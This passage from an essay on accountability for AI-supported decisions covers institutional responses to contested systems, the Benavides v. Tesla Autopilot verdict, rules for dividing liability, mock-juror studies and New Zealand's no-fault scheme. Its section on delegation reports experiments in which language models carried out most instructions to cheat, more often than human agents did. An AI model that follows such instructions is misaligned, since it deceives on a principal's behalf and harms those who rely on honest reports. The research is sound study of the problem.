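Notorious cases may give too bleak a picture, because an institution that corrects a mistake quickly rarely faces an inquiry. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) compare a wider range of cases. They gathered 87 possible cases from the AI Incident Database, earlier research and the news, and kept 43 in which people made specific demands of an identifiable institution. These range from policing and welfare to copyright and data centres, and include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, UnitedHealth and Workday. Three researchers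 coded who complained, how the institution responded and what came of it.

A case can have several outcomes, so the counts below add up to more than 43.

| Outcome | Cases out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Institution withdrew the system or feature | 16 |
| Wider change in policy or practice | 15 |
| Compensation | 6 |
| Restored what people had lost, such as a benefit or grade | 5 |
| Repaired the system | 5 |
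| Only a symbolic response, or none | 6 |
| Still unresolved, at least in part | 16 |

Institutions withdrew or repaired the system in 21 cases, so contrary evidence and public pressure often lead to change. But people received compensation or got back what they had lost in only seven cases. In 12 of the 16 withdrawals, the coding shows neither. Some of those disputes had no individual victims to compensate because they concerned plans that had not been carried out, such as a proposed data centre. In others, there were victims, and the institution withdrew the system without compensating them or restoring what they had lost.

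The counts describe this collection and can't be generalized. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which miss complaints that never became public. One of the earlier studies they drew on looked specifically at decisions to discontinue algorithms, so withdrawals are probably overrepresented. The coding is also generous in places. For example, a lawsuit over McDonald's timekeeping software is coded as resolved with compensation, although the accompanying summary describes the case as continuing.

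The study is more useful for explaining why some institutions move quickly. In August 2020 an algorithm that replaced cancelled exams lowered nearly 40 percent of British A-level grades, and the government restored the teachers' grades within days. Students all received their results at once, knew who had produced them, and could point to an existing alternative. In Idaho, disabled people sued in 2012 over a formula that set their care budgets and that the state called a trade secret. The state agreed in 2017 to replace it. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays, and the work was still incomplete in 2026. Pi and colleagues conclude that enforcing a promised change is a separate stage that can take longer than winning it.

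### Revisability on paper and in practice

The decisions in all three main cases were formally open to revision. Robodebt's recipients could appeal, subpostmasters could rebut the presumption, and any of several reviewers could have questioned the target in Minab. Often they lacked the evidence they needed to do so. Misra could dispute her own accounts, but she could not see Fujitsu's records of faults in other branches. A benefit recipient who found her old payslips still could not cite hundreds of unpublished rulings. The evidence that undermined the whole method belonged to the institution, which stood to lose money and reputation if it became public.

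Nothing reported so far suggests that anyone hid the analyst's note about Minab before the strike, so the remedy there is different. A court can order an institution like the Post Office to disclose what it knows, but such an order would not connect two databases. The children could not have appealed, and their school was already visible in recent satellite images. Someone has to be responsible for getting corrections to every list that depends on the record, and for stopping a strike if nobody has checked the record for years.

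The time an institution takes to act on a challenge is a better measure of revisability than the existence of a right to object. The Australian government gave up averaging almost five years after its lawyers' warning and 32 months after Carney's ruling. The Post Office was still defending Horizon in court nine years after the 2010 meeting about false balances. The decisive change was that the government faced a public judgment and the Post Office lost one, rather than any new discovery about the software. Pi and colleagues similarly found that an institution's costs and available alternatives could matter at least as much as the significance or visibility of the challenge.

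An institution could make such delays harder to hide by publishing why it lost each appeal and how many other decisions rest on the same ground. Under this rule, the Australian department would have had to report after March 2017 that it had lost a case about averaging, and how many other people's debts it had calculated the same way.

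## How blame and costs are divided, and what that does to conduct

An institution that has to pay for a mistake can often argue that someone else should pay part of the cost. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility between Tesla and a driver who was supposed to be supervising the company's driver-assistance system.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and keep a distance from other traffic but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and his car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot controls a car from moment to moment instead of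 recommending a decision, so the case is only a rough guide to AI-supported arrests or diagnoses.

According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the victims' side argued that the car was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot in that area, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The brief replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that McGee had overridden the car's safety functions by pressing the accelerator.

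In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed 33 percent of that, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating anyone, and did not reduce them for McGee's share. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

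Tesla's 33 percent share does not exactly measure blame, because the victims relied on strict liability and had to prove a defect but not carelessness. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that punitive damages are inappropriate in such a case, partly because the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. But Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the award implies that the jurors thought Tesla had done something much worse than sell a defective car.

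Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash. No report of a ruling on the appeal had appeared by early December. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but only about 1.6 times the total. So the larger McGee's share of the blame, the more excessive Tesla's punitive damages look, even though they punish Tesla's own conduct.

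### When one party cannot pay

Florida generally uses several liability, under which each party pays only its own share. McGee's share of the losses was about $86 million. Few private drivers could pay that much, and the victims cannot collect it from Tesla. Under joint and several liability, they could have collected all $129 million from Tesla, which could then have claimed McGee's share from him.

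Suppose a patient suffers a loss of 100 after a hospital relies on a faulty risk score. A jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to the doctor, 50 to the hospital and 30 to the supplier, which is insolvent and uninsured. Assume for now that the doctor is not the hospital's employee.

| Rule | Doctor pays | Hospital pays | Supplier pays | Patient loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 20 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
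| Joint and several, hospital pays first and absorbs the shortfall | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint and several, doctor and hospital share the shortfall by fault | 28.6 | 71.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect 100 from the hospital, which recovers 20 from the doctor but nothing from the supplier. In the last row, the doctor and the hospital divide the supplier's unpaid 30 in the ratio 20 to 50. American law usually shares a shortfall in proportion to fault (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a California case in which two parties with 10 and 40 percent of the fault bore 20 and 80 percent of the cost.

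Some states compromise by making a party liable for all the damages only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, such as 51 percent. The hospital in the example is 50 percent at fault, so the patient would recover 70. If the jury had moved one point of fault from the doctor to the hospital, she could have recovered 100.

The result also changes if the doctor is an employee, because vicarious liability adds her share to the hospital's. The hospital's share is then 70 percent, well over the threshold. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a court added an employee's 19 percent to the employer's 45 percent, which put the employer over that state's 60 percent threshold. Most operators in AI-supported decisions are employees, so this addition could often determine whether a victim recovers in full.

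Under joint liability, a party with 1 percent of the fault may have to pay for nearly all the harm because it is the only one with money. This seems unfair, and it is the usual objection to the rule. But the hospital in the example chose the supplier and could have asked about its finances and insurance. The patient could do neither, so it is fairer for the hospital to bear the risk that the supplier fails. The new European product rules also let a victim collect everything from one of several liable companies. Under any of these rules, the percentages divide only the money, and a hospital with half the fault still owes the patient a full explanation.

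### Contracts that move the cost

The hospital and the supplier may have agreed beforehand on who will bear the cost through an indemnity contract, in which one party promises to reimburse another for certain losses. Suppose the supplier is solvent after all and the hospital has promised to cover any claims arising from the software. The patient collects 30 from the supplier, the supplier recovers it from the hospital, and the hospital ends up paying 80 in total. If the supplier had made the promise instead, it would end up paying 80 and the hospital nothing.

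The patient signed neither contract, so she can still sue the same parties, and each of them still has to hand over its documents and defend what it did. If the supplier is insolvent, its indemnity is worth nothing, and the hospital has to pay its own share of 50, or the whole 100 if liability is joint. A hospital that relies on an indemnity from a small software company may therefore have much less protection than it thinks.

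Indemnities also affect how careful people are. A supplier gains less from testing its software if its customers have promised to cover every claim, which is one reason indemnities are often capped or exclude gross negligence. Nguyen and colleagues observe that companies that develop and deploy AI are well placed to negotiate these terms with each other. A small police department, however, may have to accept whatever terms its supplier offers.

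American cities usually indemnify their police officers. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that officers in 44 large departments had personally paid about 0.02 percent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights suits. If Killinger wins damages from Jager, the city of Reno will probably pay them, although Jager had to explain the arrest under oath.

### How jurors assign blame

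Jurors have considerable freedom in choosing these percentages and in deciding whether a professional was careless at all. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in the journal NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They considered two lawsuits against radiologists, one who had missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain and another who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The experimenters varied what participants learned about AI. In the brain case, the share who sided with the patient was:

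- just over 56 percent when nobody mentioned AI
- 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed
- nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it
- about a third when the AI had missed it and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants had some reason to judge him more harshly when the software had found the bleed, because a warning is a reason to look again. That reason is weaker when warnings are often false. If few scans show a bleed, most warnings may be false, as with the casino's face matches, and a careful radiologist will have to dismiss most of them. A jury that hears only about the one warning he should not have dismissed will probably think him more careless than he was.

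The way a radiologist uses the software also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, the radiologist again made the same error each time. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought he had failed in his duty when he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 percent when he had reviewed it twice. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring two reviews, but this would take more of its radiologists' time, and the experiment did not test whether they would miss fewer bleeds.

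Doctors also seem to gain some protection by following AI advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Each participant read about a cancer patient who came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give either the standard dose of a drug or a different one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

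On average, the Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For a nonstandard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's support therefore raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it.

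A doctor who thinks only about a possible lawsuit should therefore accept standard advice, and has little to lose by accepting nonstandard advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported matching results using the same story. The results cover one story about one disease, and every version ended in harm, so they don't show how often each choice leads to harm, which also affects a doctor's chance of being sued.

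### Blame that has to go somewhere else

Jurors may also blame the software, which cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in stories about harm from generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and the deletion of a company's data. Participants could first divide it among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, and about 36 percent assigned some to the AI. Participants then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault and had to divide the fault again among the others.

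One participant originally gave the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15, but later gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45. The company would have had 55 percent if it had taken over the AI's share. In most American states, the 15-point increase in the victim's share would reduce compensation for a $100,000 loss by $15,000.

In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73 percent), some of its share moved to the victim or the user. That figure overstates the concern because it includes people who only scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Only 26 of 95 responses, or 27 percent, shifted more blame to victims or users than scaling up would. Some of those changes may be random, since no comparison group answered the questions twice without learning anything new. Still, the results point to a practical danger if a jury treats software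 as a wrongdoer and the law then removes it from the case, because the injured person may have to absorb some of the software's share.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Jurors who knew about such a rule might invent fault for a rich company so that the victim could collect. But participants who learned about such rules seldom changed their fault percentages enough to alter who had to pay, doing so in 10 of 258 responses, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about proportional rules. Joint liability would not help, however, when the AI's share of fault moves to the victim, because a victim's own fault is subtracted first.

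Other experiments have found that people place more blame on suppliers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)*, participants blamed an AI's developer more than either the AI or its user, though the ratings depended heavily on how the story described the AI. Institutions appear less often in this research. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a study of AI in surgery, summarises earlier findings that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. It also mentions experimental evidence that people blame institutions more when AI was involved. People's judgments evidently depend on their own position and on which parties the story includes, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a jury's percentages as measurements.

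### Whether liability makes suppliers more careful

The business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict will discourage innovation because the jury punished Tesla for offering one new safety technology without others, so a company could protect itself by offering none. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which like the business groups has an obvious interest in the answer, replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

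Dividing the damages can weaken a supplier's incentive to make its product safer. Suppose it could prevent a loss of 100 by spending 40 on a safer design. If it expects to pay only 30 because the doctor and the hospital will also be at fault, it saves money by keeping the old design. Joint liability does not change this if the supplier can recover the others' shares from them. But if the supplier expects the doctor and the hospital to be careful, it expects to be the only party at fault and to owe all 100, so the safer design is worth the 40. A supplier therefore has the weakest incentive when it knows its customers will use the product carelessly. This may be why the victims in *Benavides* emphasised features that would have limited careless use.

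### Whether responsibility makes clinicians more careful

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability (2026)* uses a mathematical model to examine how liability might affect both doctors and suppliers. In the model, a tool is less accurate for one group of patients. When liability is low, doctors use the tool too much for that group because they earn money by using it. At intermediate levels, they use it too little because they fear lawsuits. When liability is high enough, the supplier makes the tool equally accurate for everyone, and doctors start to overuse it again. This is theory, but it shows why a study of only a small increase in liability could be misleading about the effects of a large one.

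In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested how physicians respond when told how much responsibility they bear. They randomly assigned 96 Chinese physicians to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could then revise the diagnosis.

| What the physicians learned about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
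|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician bears all of it | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility appear when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, although with groups this small the true effect could be anywhere from 9 percentage points worse to 10 points better. This doesn't support the idea that an institution can make decisions more accurate just by announcing that the operator is accountable for them, though no physician in the study faced a real lawsuit. The reminders did help, but they may have worked by prompting physicians to think again at the right moment, with responsibility playing little part. Equal sharing did poorly, which is consistent with the worry that people make less effort when responsibility is divided,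 but the difference from the control group could be due to chance.

Physicians say that the law affects how they work. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems (2025)*, all ten physicians interviewed worried about colleagues relying on AI uncritically, which could amount to negligence. One also worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. That concern seems justified, given how mock jurors treated the radiologist who disagreed with the software. Yet an institution needs such records to check how well its staff review the system's advice. These studies all concern clinicians, and officials with immunity may respond differently.

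### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 percent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest.

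Other participants had software report for them. When they had to specify what it should report for each possible roll, about 75 percent chose honest rules. About half were honest when they trained the software by choosing one of three sets of examples. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose complete accuracy. A study of 597 people and another of 801 gave very similar results.

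Köbis and colleagues think people find it easier to cheat when they do not have to state the lie. The dial let participants ask for more profit and leave the method to the software. If managers behave similarly, investigators who ask only whether anyone ordered the misconduct will often find that nobody did. They would also have to ask what goal the managers set and what the managers expected it to lead to. NaviHealth's target for the length of nursing home stays was a similar goal, because it did not require coordinators to refuse care to any particular patient. However, people rather than software had to meet that target.

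The experiments also compared how human and machine agents responded to written instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60 to 95 percent, depending on the task. Ending the instructions with an explicit ban on the particular lie was the most effective way to reduce this. The models were versions of GPT-4, Llama and Claude that have since been replaced, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Even so, an institution that replaces its staff with software loses people who might have refused to cheat.

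The experiments are limited evidence about accountability. Participants could earn at most 60 cents from the die rolls, and Köbis and colleagues did not vary whether anyone would have to explain a lie or be penalized for it. So the studies show that the form of delegation affects honesty, but not how much honesty would recover if people expected to answer for the result.

### Compensation without fault

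These problems with percentages arise because victims must usually show who was responsible before anyone pays them. Under no-fault compensation, a fund pays if the scheme covers that kind of injury.

New Zealand has the broadest such scheme. Since 1974 a public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation, has paid for treatment of accidental injuries and normally replaced 80 percent of lost earnings. In return, injured people cannot sue for compensatory damages for anything the scheme covers, though courts can still award punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Since 2005 patients have not had to prove medical error to claim for an injury caused by treatment. The law counts failures of equipment and of a hospital's administrative systems as part of treatment. If software led a doctor to prescribe a harmful dose, the patient could probably claim without showing that the doctor, the hospital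 or the supplier was at fault.

The scheme is cheap to run, and administration has taken roughly 10 percent of the corporation's spending. In an American study of malpractice claims, lawyers, experts and other administration cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation, or about 35 percent of the combined total. The comparison is rough because the New Zealand figure covers all accidents, many of which are simpler than medical injuries.

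But a simple claims process does not ensure that people use it. A review of New Zealand hospital records from 1998 found that for every successful claim, there were about 30 injuries that might have qualified. The rules were stricter then, but many patients may not have known that their treatment had injured them. A patient whose doctor relied on faulty software may be even less likely to know.

Missed diagnoses also bring back some questions about fault. Illness by itself is not an accident, so the corporation must decide whether a failure in care made the patient's condition worse. The country's Court of Appeal held in 2017 that such a failure requires some departure from a standard. If a program misses 5 percent of tumours, as expected, a patient whose tumour it missed might therefore receive nothing.

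### Paying victims while nobody answers

Critics object that no-fault schemes compensate victims without making anyone answer for the harm. The New Zealand scheme is vulnerable to this objection because taxes and general levies fund its compensation for treatment injuries, so a hospital that buys bad software does not pay more than one that tests its software carefully.

New Zealand holds people to account through a separate process. Anyone can complain free of charge to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate hospitals as well as individual professionals, publish findings, recommend apologies or changes, and refer serious cases for disciplinary proceedings. This is a forum in Bovens's sense, and it may serve many patients better than a lawsuit, since research on the complaints found that people more often wanted an explanation or protection for future patients than punishment.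 But the commissioner's powers concern health providers, so an overseas software company may well fall outside them.

Few patients use this process either. Another study based on the 1998 records found that fewer than 1 percent of injuries from treatment led to a complaint. Even among serious, preventable injuries, only about 4 percent did. Lawsuits also leave most harm unexamined. In New York in 1984, fewer than 2 percent of patients whom doctors had injured through negligence made a malpractice claim.

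Some evidence also suggests that the threat of damages is not the only thing that keeps doctors careful. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue for malpractice but other patients could. The soldiers received care that was about 5 percent less intensive, with no measurable effect on their health. The study does not show what would happen if nobody could hold doctors to account, because these doctors still faced professional discipline and also treated patients who could sue.

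New Zealand's scheme mainly covers physical injury, so it would not pay for a wrongful arrest or a stopped benefit. But a no-fault scheme can cover lost liberty. With some exceptions, Germany compensates people it detained before trial if a court acquits them or the authorities drop the case. In 2020 it set the payment at €75 a day, plus proven financial losses. At that rate, Osorio would have received about €1,050 for his two weeks in custody, without having to prove that Detective Kilmer misled a court. He would not have learned from the payment how Kilmer came to identify him, but German law allows a separate claim against the state for an official's misconduct, so he could have accepted the money and still sought an explanation.
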